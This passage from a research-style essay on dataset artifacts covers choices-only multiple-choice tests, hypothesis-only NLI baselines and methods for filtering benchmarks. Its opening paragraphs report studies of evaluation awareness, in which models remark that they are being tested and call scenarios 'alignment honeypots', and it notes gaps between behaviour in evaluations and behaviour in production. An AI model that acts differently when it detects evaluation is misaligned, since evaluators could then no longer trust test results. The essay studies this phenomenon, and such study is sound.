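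Writers A and B would provide a clearer test, because "not" has opposite implications in their hypotheses. A researcher could train a model on both writers' examples, then add or remove A's typical full stop and change nothing else. If the predicted label changed, the model would be using the punctuation to interpret "not". Geva and colleagues' experiments don't isolate such cases, so they don't show how much of the effect in OpenBookQA depends on recognising the writer.

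Researchers can ask a large language model about a prompt's origin without adding a classifier. But the question may lead the model to look for signs it would otherwise have ignored, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously. Unprompted remarks are therefore useful evidence. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often remark that an interaction is a test and guess what it is meant to measure, sometimes wrongly. The absence of such remarks is harder to interpret. In the six models Heidari and colleagues studied, at least 93.9% of responses to the honesty benchmark contained no sign of recognition, and the internal measure barely predicted which responses did.

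In some remarks, models even name a probable builder. According to a forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's model Muse Spark mentioned Apollo and METR, two organisations that test AI systems, in its reasoning during an evaluation by Apollo. It also called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning set-ups meant to tempt a model into misbehaving. This does not show that the model had learned how these organisations work, since it may just have read their names alongside descriptions of similar tests.

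## Language models answering multiple-choice questions without the question

A language model that recognises a prompt as an exam question may also have learned something about how people write exams. To test this, researchers give the model only the answer options of a multiple-choice question, without the question itself, and ask it to pick the right one.

This choices-only test resembles the hypothesis-only baseline in NLI, in which a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone can learn the habits of the people who wrote them. But the large language model is usually not trained on the benchmark. It gets only a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, so it must have learned any habit it exploits from those examples or from its earlier training, which probably included many exams written by other people.

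### Test-wise people

Human test-takers also use clues in the options. In 1965, Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined test-wiseness as a person's capacity to get a high score by using features of the test or the testing situation. Some of the strategies they listed work on any test, such as managing time and eliminating options that are clearly wrong. Others depend on who wrote the test. Test-wise people consider what the author intended and answer at the level of sophistication the author expects. They also notice unintended cues, such as an author's tendency to make right answers longer, qualify them more carefully or put them in the middle.

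Give-away words like "sleeping" are unintended cues. Considering what the author intended is closer to learning the habits of dataset builders, because it requires some idea of a person with a purpose.

In 1982, Smith gave adults only the options from multiple-choice questions, and they chose the right ones more often than chance would predict. Writers try to make wrong options plausible, so each wrong option often shares something with the right one. In one of Smith's examples, the options are "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". The right answer is "before breakfast", the only option that combines a time of day with food.

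Test writers may not notice that they leave such clues. *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students* (Carter, 1986) found that seventh-graders were good at using the clues in a deliberately faulty test, while teachers seemed unaware that they provide them. In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985), 39 entering medical students averaged 64.1% and 65.7% on two versions of a test built to measure six test-wiseness strategies.

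Millman and colleagues considered test-wiseness logically independent of knowledge of the subject. Rogers and Bateson disputed this in 1991, arguing that test-takers need some of that knowledge to use the cues effectively. This also complicates the results for language models, which have learned a great deal about most subjects.

### Scores from the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2 with choices-only prompts from three benchmarks. ARC has school science questions, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. Each prompt included between 5 and 25 solved examples, also without their questions.

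The models beat the majority-class baseline of about 25% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right options and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the answers.

Balepur and colleagues also trained T5 on the options alone, and it scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but close to the baseline on ARC. T5 had much less pretraining than the four prompted models, so it had to rely more on patterns in the benchmark. The prompted models' success on ARC therefore probably came from knowledge they already had. However, ARC's training set is far smaller than HellaSwag's, so T5 may have missed patterns it would have learned from more examples.

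### Three possible explanations

The models might have seen the test questions in training and memorised the answers. Balepur and colleagues (2024) checked this with prompts that included the question but gave no useful information about the options. They repeated the right answer under all four letters, left the options blank, or removed them altogether. A model could pick the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy was slightly above the baseline in one case and no better in the others.

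These prompts test whether a model remembers the letter of the right answer. The results make that unlikely, but they do not rule out that it remembers the answer's wording. A model that remembered only the wording would fail all three prompts but could still recognise the right answer in a choices-only prompt.

Another possibility is that some options look right by themselves. To test this, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They converted the replies into a score comparable to accuracy on four options:

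- 1/4 if the model rejected every option, since it would then have to guess
- 0 if it accepted one or more options but not the right one
- 1/k if it accepted k options, including the right one

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that the models compare the options, for instance by favouring an even number among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. (The researchers left out Falcon, which did very poorly on single options even with the question.)

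The scores on ARC and MMLU may also be lower because true-or-false replies discard information. Suppose a model assigns one option a 40% chance of being right and the other three 20% each. If it judges each option separately, it rejects all four and scores 0.25. Given all four together, it can pick the most likely one without using any relationship between them.

The third explanation is that models work out the question from the options. The researchers asked each model to write a question to fit the options, then had it answer that question using the same options. Given four statements about rubber, such as "rubber is a nonconductor", Falcon wrote a question about why people who work with electrical equipment wear rubber-soled shoes. The real question asked why electricians wear rubber boots and gloves.

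In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher with their own question than with a random one from the same benchmark. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a random question could mislead a model in a way that an irrelevant one might not.

The researchers checked by hand 50 right and 50 wrong answers that LLaMA-2 gave on ARC to questions it had written itself. For 43 of the right answers, one of the options answered the question LLaMA-2 had written, and 42% of those 43 questions tested the same knowledge as the original. None of the questions behind the wrong answers tested the same knowledge as the original.

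In a separate sample of 100 inferred questions, 28 matched the original, 57 were answerable but different, and 15 had no answer among the options. One of the researchers answered the questions with the help of Google. The matching questions always led to the right option, but the 57 different ones led to it only 29.3% of the time, barely more often than guessing. An inferred question helps mainly when it matches the original, and Balepur and colleagues conclude that inferring the question can't fully explain the choices-only scores.

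### Models that reason before answering

Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers some evidence of how they choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. The prompts contained no solved examples, so the models could rely only on their earlier training.

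Every model scored well above chance without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gives 25%. The prompt told models to use "any strategy necessary", but a standard prompt lowered most scores only slightly. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option also made little difference. GPT-5 Mini's ARC score, for instance, fell from 52.9% to 48.5%.

Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the choices, and in 25 or 27 when they also saw the question. The paper gives the higher count in its introduction and the lower one in its results section, where it calls the improvements significant. It doesn't explain the difference, but two of the 27 gains may not have been statistically significant. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's choices-only score only slightly.

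The researchers then read 180 of the choices-only reasoning traces on ARC, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3. They found five strategies, which a model could combine:

| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Looks for an option that is true by itself | Organisms "need energy to survive" |
| Eliminating options | Rejects options that are false | Rabbits don't eat mice |
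| Naming patterns | Describes how the options are related | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guesses the question and answers it | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using shallow cues | Relies on something unrelated to the subject | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

A few traces did not support the model's answer. A second researcher labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed with 93% of the labels.

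On ARC, the odds of a right answer were about half as high when a trace contained a shallow cue. The other four strategies had no clear effect on ARC, and none of the five had a clear effect on MMLU. This suggests that shallow cues were not the main source of right answers, although such cues may appear in traces mostly when the model has no better basis for an answer.

Guessing at the question did not by itself make the models more likely to answer correctly, but guessing it correctly did. When the models got the answer right on ARC, 83% of their inferred questions matched the original in meaning, compared with 9% when they got it wrong. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

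These contrasts are partly automatic, because a model that has inferred the real question and knows the subject will usually pick the right option. The overall rate is a better measure of how well the models infer questions. If the sample contained about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, roughly 46% of the inferred questions on ARC matched the real ones. LLaMA-2's rate was 28%, although the two studies collected the questions differently.

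### Inference or memory

A model might also recover a question by remembering it. None of the inferred questions in either study matched the original word for word, which counts against exact recall. But Balepur and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they can't rule out leaked test questions, and a model could remember the content of a question without its wording.

More recent work treats the ability to recover questions as a sign of memorisation. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. In September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. When tested, it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected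 all 156 deliberate mismatches.

Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that a model can't guess a specific clinical question by chance. They also grant that it could infer the question from distinctive options, which would look the same as remembering it. Models that answered more questions correctly in the ordinary test also reconstructed more questions, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation doesn't show whether the models remembered or inferred the questions, since a stronger model may be better at both.

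Even if every reconstruction came from memory, memory of whole questions would explain less than half of the models' ordinary scores. Questions that a model answered correctly but could not reconstruct made up 55.9% to 71.0% of the total, depending on the model. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not ask the models to choose an answer from the options alone, so their results don't show whether choices-only accuracy has risen since GPT-5.

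### How far to trust the traces

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Balepur and colleagues (2025) ran three checks before relying on the reasoning traces. The models passed all three.

Models kept the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than expected by chance. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could read a model's reasoning trace and identify the option it had chosen. But a trace would pass this check even if the model had picked the option for some other reason and then made up an argument for it.

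The remaining check used 42 ARC questions whose options the researchers had altered, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. However, "banana" is easy to notice among scientific explanations. A model could favor the right answer because it is a few words longer than the others and never mention this, so the traces may understate how much models use shallow cues. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as "soft evidence".

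In one case, the researchers tested a stated reason by changing the options. The hidden question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that most of the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a right answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle, as one would expect if the trace had given the real reason. More experiments of this kind would be better evidence than the three general checks.

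### A skill or a flaw

Balepur and colleagues (2025) argue that choices-only success isn't always a flaw, because recalling facts, eliminating false options and inferring the question all use abilities that the benchmark is meant to test, or more demanding ones. Given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees, which required knowing that trees are renewable.

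If a model answers by inferring the missing question, there is a good defence of its ordinary score. A model that can answer a question it has inferred could presumably also answer that question when asked. It also has no need to guess the question when the question is present, and the researchers found no guessing in traces from the full test. Shallow cues are more worrying, because they can lead a model to the right option even if it could not have answered the question.

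Models may answer without the question by inferring it from the options, but this is a weak defence of the benchmark. When Nananukul and Kejriwal kept the medical questions but removed the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the model can no longer guess among four options. But the drop also means that options often help a model reach an answer it would not have produced without them. Options that reveal the question may do the same for a model that only partly knows the subject.

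Skill is also hard to distinguish from reliance on shallow cues. Choosing trees from a list of resources and choosing a car engine from a list of kitchen objects both involve finding the odd one out. The first hidden question was about renewability, which does set trees apart, but the second was about exothermic reactions, which have nothing to do with kitchens. A model that can't see the question can't be sure which difference matters.

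### The questioner or the subject

Knowledge of the subject is not enough to infer the question. Among oil, coal, trees and aluminum, "Which is renewable?" has exactly one right answer, and so does "Which is a metal?". To choose between such questions, a model needs some idea of what people ask. In terms of probability,

P(question | options) ∝ P(question) × P(options | question)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(question) is how often exam writers ask the question, and P(options | question) is how likely they are to offer these options with it. Both describe the people who write exams. Knowledge of the subject is what lets the model answer the question once it has guessed it.

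Suppose, with invented numbers, that exam writers ask for a renewable resource twice as often as for a metal, and that they are three times as likely to use these four options for the renewable-resource question as for the metal question. The odds are then six to one that the question was about renewable resources, so "trees" has about an 86% chance of being correct. In its trace, the model reasoned in a similar but rougher way, favouring the renewable-resource question because teachers commonly ask it.

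A model could learn both quantities from many exams, much as a classifier learns that "sleeping" tends to go with the contradiction label. It would not have to represent any particular author or that author's reasons for choosing these options. A model that successfully infers questions has therefore learned how exam writers usually behave, which is still compatible with the regularity reading.

Some traces do mention an author. Given four types of chart, one model wrote that "the test designer wants to differentiate between these chart types", then chose the stem-and-leaf plot, largely because it is the least common of the four. Given the numbers −1, +1, −2 and +2, a model chose +1, partly because of its "frequency in test design". In the chart example, the model attributed a purpose to the designer, but it could have picked the least common chart without doing so.

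## Attempts to remove artifacts

Dataset builders can try to remove artifacts by filtering the examples, changing the writing task or changing who does the writing. Each repair also tests how hard a builder's artifacts are to remove. The fairest check is to train a new partial-input model on the repaired data, because a classifier trained before the repair can only detect the old patterns.

### Filtering the wrong answers

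Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering in *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right option is the ending of the video's real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong ones, so no crowdworker had to invent a false sentence. But a model's endings might look different from real captions, so the researchers kept only those that simple classifiers could not spot:

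1. The language model writes 1,023 different endings for each context, and nine of them become the provisional wrong answers.
2. The program picks 80% of the contexts at random and trains a classifier on them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, it looks for wrong answers that the classifier finds less convincing than the real ending. It replaces up to two per context with endings from the pool that the classifier finds more convincing.
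4. It splits the contexts again and repeats the process until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four simple models that used features such as length and word choice, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. The fastText classifier, which had scored 67.0% on SNLI's hypotheses, scored 26.9% on SWAG's endings alone, where chance is 25%. A stronger model still reached about 43%, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

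BERT, released soon afterwards, scored 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it scored 74.8% without the context, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. To find out why the filter had failed, they ran it again with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%. On endings from GPT, a better language model, it fell below 30%.

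If all 1,023 endings carry the same trace of the language model that generated them, filtering cannot remove it, because a filter only selects from those endings.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to generate wrong answers and BERT to filter them, and added longer texts from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%. The researchers expected that better models would eventually solve this dataset too, perhaps through new spurious patterns, and recommended building another one when that happened.

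In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question or context. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset that other researchers had already published. Models prompted with only the options had done worse on GoldenSwag than on the original, so making the answers harder for a prompted model to guess evidently doesn't remove the patterns a trained model can learn.

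### Deleting predictable examples

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of replacement answers. AFLite, a later method, only deletes examples, so builders can apply it to a finished dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested it on SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They first trained RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn every other sentence pair into a list of numbers. AFLite then trained many simple linear classifiers on random parts of these data and tested each on the examples it had not trained on. For each example, this gives

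predictability = correct predictions / all predictions made while the example was held out

AFLite deletes the most predictable examples, trains new classifiers on the rest, and repeats until few predictable examples remain. The repetition matters because each deletion changes the patterns in the remaining data.

At its strictest setting, AFLite reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. The table gives accuracy on the original data, on the filtered data, and after training on a random sample of the same size:

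| | Original SNLI | Random 92,000 | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The hypothesis-only score fell by more than 20 points but stayed well above a third. People also did worse. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete examples that are simply easy. This is hard to avoid, because the features came from a model that took both sentences as input. AFLite can't separate the examples such a model got right by comparing the sentences from those it got right because of the word "sleeping".

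Still, models had been learning something unhelpful from the deleted examples. RoBERTa trained on a less strictly filtered version, with 182,000 examples, did better on the HANS sentences in which word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. For example, when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%, while training on a random sample of the same size gave 19.6%. On most other tests of this kind, filtering made little difference.

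*HypoNLI* used a simpler method, deleting every training example whose hypothesis contained a give-away pattern of up to three words. The threshold is the probability above which a pattern counts as a give-away. The scores below are for InferSent, a model from 2017, on examples whose patterns point to the right label (easy) or to a wrong one (hard):

| Threshold | Training data kept | All | Easy | Hard |
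|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| 0.8 | 67.4% | 82.9% | 90.4% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 43.8% | 80.9% | 86.4% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 | 19.8% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |

The strictest threshold removed 96% of SNLI and left a gap of 8.6 points between accuracy on easy and hard examples. The gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at easy examples, and accuracy on hard ones never rose by more than 2.6 points. Some of the loss came from having less training data. But training on a random 4% of SNLI gave 93.8% accuracy on easy examples and 48.7% on hard ones, a gap of 45.1 points, so the deletions did make the model less dependent on the artifacts.

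Builders can also keep every example and change how much each one counts. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) weighted each training example by

weight = 1 / P(label | hypothesis)

Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the same give-away, and 84 are contradictions, 8 are entailments and 8 are neutral. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.84, or about 1.19, and each of the others gets a weight of 12.5. The three labels then have the same total weight, 100, and the give-away no longer predicts the label. Because a small error in a low probability causes a large error in the weight, the researchers smoothed the formula.

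With moderate smoothing, a hypothesis-only model trained on the weighted data did little better than chance on SNLI. A full-input model's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 78.9% on the SNLI test set but rose from 73.8% to 75.4% on the hard examples. It also rose about half a point on SICK and on JOCI, two datasets whose hypotheses crowdworkers had not written to fit an assigned label. The choice of smoothing affects these small gains outside SNLI.

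Zhang and colleagues also found that an unweighted hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI did better than chance on MultiNLI and SICK, though not on JOCI. Crowdworkers' habits could explain the MultiNLI result, since its writers had almost the same assignment as SNLI's. But rules produced SICK's sentences, so part of the pattern must have another source. Negation may be a convenient way to make a contradiction for people and rules alike. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such patterns should be removed.

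### Too little balance or too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't succeed in general. Too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, and too much removes the signal a model is supposed to learn.

In the balanced version of the four pizza sentences, no single word predicts the sentiment, but "wasn't" and "delicious" together always mean a negative review. To balance pairs of words too, a builder would need half of the reviews with "wasn't delicious" to be positive, which would make the labels nonsense. Longer sentences only postpone the problem, because combinations of six words can still predict the label after every combination of up to five is balanced. If combinations of every length were balanced, a model would have nothing to learn.

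This is a strong argument against the hope of some developers of filtering methods that every artifact could be removed automatically. It is weaker against partial repairs. AFLite left many patterns in SNLI, but models trained on the filtered data still did better on HANS. Gardner and colleagues want to balance single words mainly in tests of understanding, where a model should have to read combinations like "wasn't delicious".

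Builders can also decide in advance which features to balance. For example, the number of exclamation marks in a hypothesis can't make it true or false, so removing the correlation between that number and the label discards no meaning. Balancing only works for features that someone has thought of, and some of the most predictive features, such as negation, do affect meaning.

### Writing against a model

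Another approach is to have people write examples that a trained model gets wrong. If the model relies on an artifact, the writers have a reason to avoid that artifact or use it to mislead the model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method for *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI). A crowdworker saw a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and then saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers checked the label whenever the model was wrong.

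After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again. The first opponent was BERT, and in the two later rounds it was a group of RoBERTa models. The test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and passed the check. The table shows how RoBERTa did on them, with SNLI for comparison:

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
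|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% |
| Those two, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| Those two, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset | Everything | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

In the first row, the habits of SNLI's and MultiNLI's writers were useless on ANLI, but ANLI's writers had left patterns of their own. Once the hypothesis-only model had also trained on ANLI, it scored 10 to 16 points above chance.

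Writing examples to fool a model may even create some artifacts. Suppose the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. A worker who needs an entailment can fool it by using "not", while one who needs a contradiction has to avoid the word. The model then filters the examples, as in the rejection-sampling account of habits, and "not" becomes a sign of entailment. A classifier trained on the old data would do slightly worse than chance on such examples, as it did in round 2.

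In the last two rounds, RoBERTa scored only two or three points higher with the passage than without it. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tests. The comparison also puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because workers had chosen those examples to fool it. XLNet, a similar model that workers had not been trying to fool, scored 48.3% in round 3.

Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the ANLI test set, so that no model could train on their writing. Before training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the whole test and 31.4% on the reserved workers' examples, so those examples were no harder. After training on ANLI, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. BERT scored 19.8% and 19.9% before, and 49.3% and 44.2% after. A few points of the improvement therefore probably came from familiarity with particular writers, as in Geva and colleagues' experiments, although Nie and colleagues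 call the effect negligible.

### Changing the writing task

If the assignment causes the artifacts, a different assignment might prevent them. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared MultiNLI's assignment with four alternatives. In one, writers received a whole paragraph as the premise. In two others, they edited text already in the boxes, either the premise itself or a similar sentence. In the last, they wrote sentences that were true, or false, of one premise but not of a similar one. About ten professional annotators produced 8,500 examples for each version.

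All four alternatives weakened the links between words and labels. Editing the premise worked best. It largely eliminated the association between negation and contradiction, and no strong new association replaced it. This is good evidence that writers had relied on stock contradictions partly because they started with a blank text box. A writer who starts from the premise can contradict it by changing "promote" to "demote", without using "nobody" or describing a man asleep.

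Bowman and colleagues trained models on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks. The original assignment reliably gave the best results, even though the other versions produced cleaner data. Writers took three to four minutes per prompt with every version, so the pre-filled boxes did not save time as the researchers had hoped.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) went further and had workers only label sentence pairs, not write them. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, a program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or paired an English sentence with the machine translation of a related foreign-language sentence. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the same budget paid for about twice as many examples.

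Nobody invented a false sentence for these datasets, but the way the program chose pairs left a mark. In the news data, Vania and colleagues measured the share of distinct words that the two sentences had in common:

| | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers wrote the hypothesis | 23.5% | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| Program paired existing sentences | 46.6% | 21.8% | 23.0% |

Word overlap had become a much stronger clue to entailment, probably because two independently written sentences rarely entail each other unless they are almost the same. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this clue, so a builder who relied on that check alone might have thought the problem was solved. Models trained on the paired sentences also did no better on other NLI tests than models trained on half as many written ones.

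### Language models as writers

Replacing crowdworkers with language models eliminates human haste, but the models are still given the same assignment. Hypothesis-only classifiers score 86% to 96% on the resulting data, higher than on SNLI. Wrong labels are not the cause. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

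The classifiers were also tested on hypotheses from writers they had not been trained on. BERT trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 16 points more than on new hypotheses from the same human writers. It scored 70% on Llama 2's and 65% on Mistral's. A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 65% on SNLI.

GPT-4 seems to have followed the crowdworkers' habits more consistently than the crowdworkers did. It received the same instructions and may also have learned the style from SNLI, which was public. Its hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise, so it did not simply copy the dataset.

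Better instructions may reduce artifacts. The classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on MultiNLI did much worse on model-written hypotheses when the model was instructed to avoid known artifacts. But ANLI had also appeared free of artifacts when tested with a classifier trained on older data, so this result doesn't show what a classifier could learn from the new hypotheses.

In multiple-choice tests, builders often use a model to write only the wrong options, which makes authorship a clue to the answer. MMLU has four options per question. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which received the options without the questions, scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 25% and 10% respectively. One would expect similar scores if the classifier could recognise and discard the six added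 options, then do as well on the other four as it did on MMLU. The experiment doesn't establish that it worked this way, and the two tests don't contain exactly the same questions.

The pattern also appears in other tests that language models helped write. The classifier scored 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%, and 61% on a version of MMLU in which a model wrote both the questions and the options.

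### Three versions of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its builders have had to repair it once. In early 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed that a small classifier could do very well on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options often expressed the same idea in different words. Since only one option could be right, the odd one out was a good guess.

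The builders responded with a version that has two options per question, the best correct answer and the best incorrect one, so that neither is the odd one out. But Chandak and colleagues' classifier, given only the answer options, scored 83% on this version, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues investigated the remaining clues. A logistic regression using six surface features of an answer, including its length and its numbers of negations and hedging words, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

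They then removed the pairs that most reinforced these differences, one question at a time, and refitted the classifier after each removal. Once the clues were weak enough, the program restored any pair it could without exceeding the limit. Of the 790 questions, 476 remained. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.715 to 0.528.

Balancing negation has a drawback that Namjoo and colleagues partly acknowledge: it makes the test less typical of the subject, just as a balanced set of pizza reviews is unlike what customers write. The questions concern misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial, and negation is a natural way to express one.

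The cleaned version also guarantees balance only for the six features. A language model given the answers can use many other features, and it can sometimes recognise a true statement without seeing the question. Some of the 83% on the earlier version therefore probably reflects knowledge, which stylistic balancing would not and should not remove.

Old artifacts can also spread when builders reuse data. Namjoo and colleagues applied the six features to HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot invented answers, and got an AUC of 0.973. The invented answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, along with their labels.

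### Auditing the test and removing the options

More builders could find such patterns before publication if they trained a partial-input model on the test itself, as Brown and colleagues proposed in November 2025. Their method also scores each question by how easily a model trained on the other questions can answer it without the image. The builders can then rewrite the questions that are easiest to answer this way, vary their answers or delete them.

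For VSI-Bench, the test of spatial reasoning about videos, the team wrote filters by hand for each type of question and deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They then compared the full and filtered tests using a video model that had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Without the video, the model scored 44.7 on the full test and 32.0 on the filtered one. With the video, it scored 57.1 and 48.7. The video therefore raised the score by 12.4 points on the full test and 16.7 on the filtered one. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered.

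The repair was incomplete, since training on similar questions improved the model's score without the video by 18.8 points on the original test and still improved it by 11.7 points on the cleaned one. The deletions also changed what the test covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. An automatic version of the procedure gained less than the hand-written filters. Such an audit can only find patterns that its model can learn, so a stronger model could exploit the ones it missed, as BERT did on SWAG.

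Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options from multiple-choice questions. In answer matching, one model writes its own answer to the question, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. Without the reference, the second model would have to be able to answer the question itself.

One comparison of the methods used difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Scott's π measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Answer matching by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 as a judge without the reference answer. Ordinary multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right options for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

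Answer matching removes the distractors, along with any clues in them. It works only for questions specific enough to have one recognisable answer, so builders have to rewrite or drop many existing questions. It also does not address builders' habits in choosing questions and answers. VSI-Bench's numerical questions never had options, yet a language model's score on them rose from 24.0 to 46.0 after it was trained on the text of the other questions, without any video. The same training raised its score on the multiple-choice questions less, from 25.5 to 39.1.

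## Whether learning a habit means modelling the person behind it

To clean a dataset, a builder only has to know that a pattern is there. It is a separate question whether a model that learned the pattern has thereby learned something about the people who caused it. One argument that it has goes like this:

1. Dataset builders' decisions leave patterns in the data.
2. Some of these patterns predict the labels.
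3. Trained models use the patterns.
4. A model that uses a pattern caused by a builder's habit has learned the habit.
5. So models readily acquire information about the people who build their tasks.

The story cloze task and the hypothesis-only baselines are good evidence that builders leave patterns that predict labels. Many trained models use these patterns, but to different degrees. RoBERTa, for instance, changed its answers to fit most of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises.

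The argument is weakest where it says that models learn a habit, because that can mean two things. A model can learn that "sleeping" goes with contradiction, which is an effect of the workers' habit, or that people who need a false caption in a hurry tend to think of sleep, which is a fact about the workers. "Information about builders" is ambiguous in the same way. In the statistical sense, one thing carries information about another if knowing the first changes the odds on the second. A classifier's weight for "sleeping" carries information about SNLI's workers in this sense, because a researcher who looked at the weight could conclude something about how they wrote. That doesn't show that the classifier represents the workers, since a worn stair also carries information about the people who climbed it without representing them.

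The conclusion follows on the regularity reading for any model that uses the patterns. The source reading also requires the model to distinguish writers or datasets, as in the example of two workers who use "not" in opposite ways. Geva and colleagues' results don't establish how often that happens. The conclusion doesn't follow on the builder reading, because nothing in the argument concerns purposes.

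### A generator with nobody behind it

A program could generate fake SNLI hypotheses by picking a label and drawing words at random, according to how often each word occurs in the real hypotheses with that label. The output would be gibberish that nobody wrote. But a Naive Bayes classifier learns only these word frequencies, so one trained on enough of the gibberish would learn almost exactly the same frequencies as one trained on the workers' sentences, and would score about the same on SNLI's real test set.

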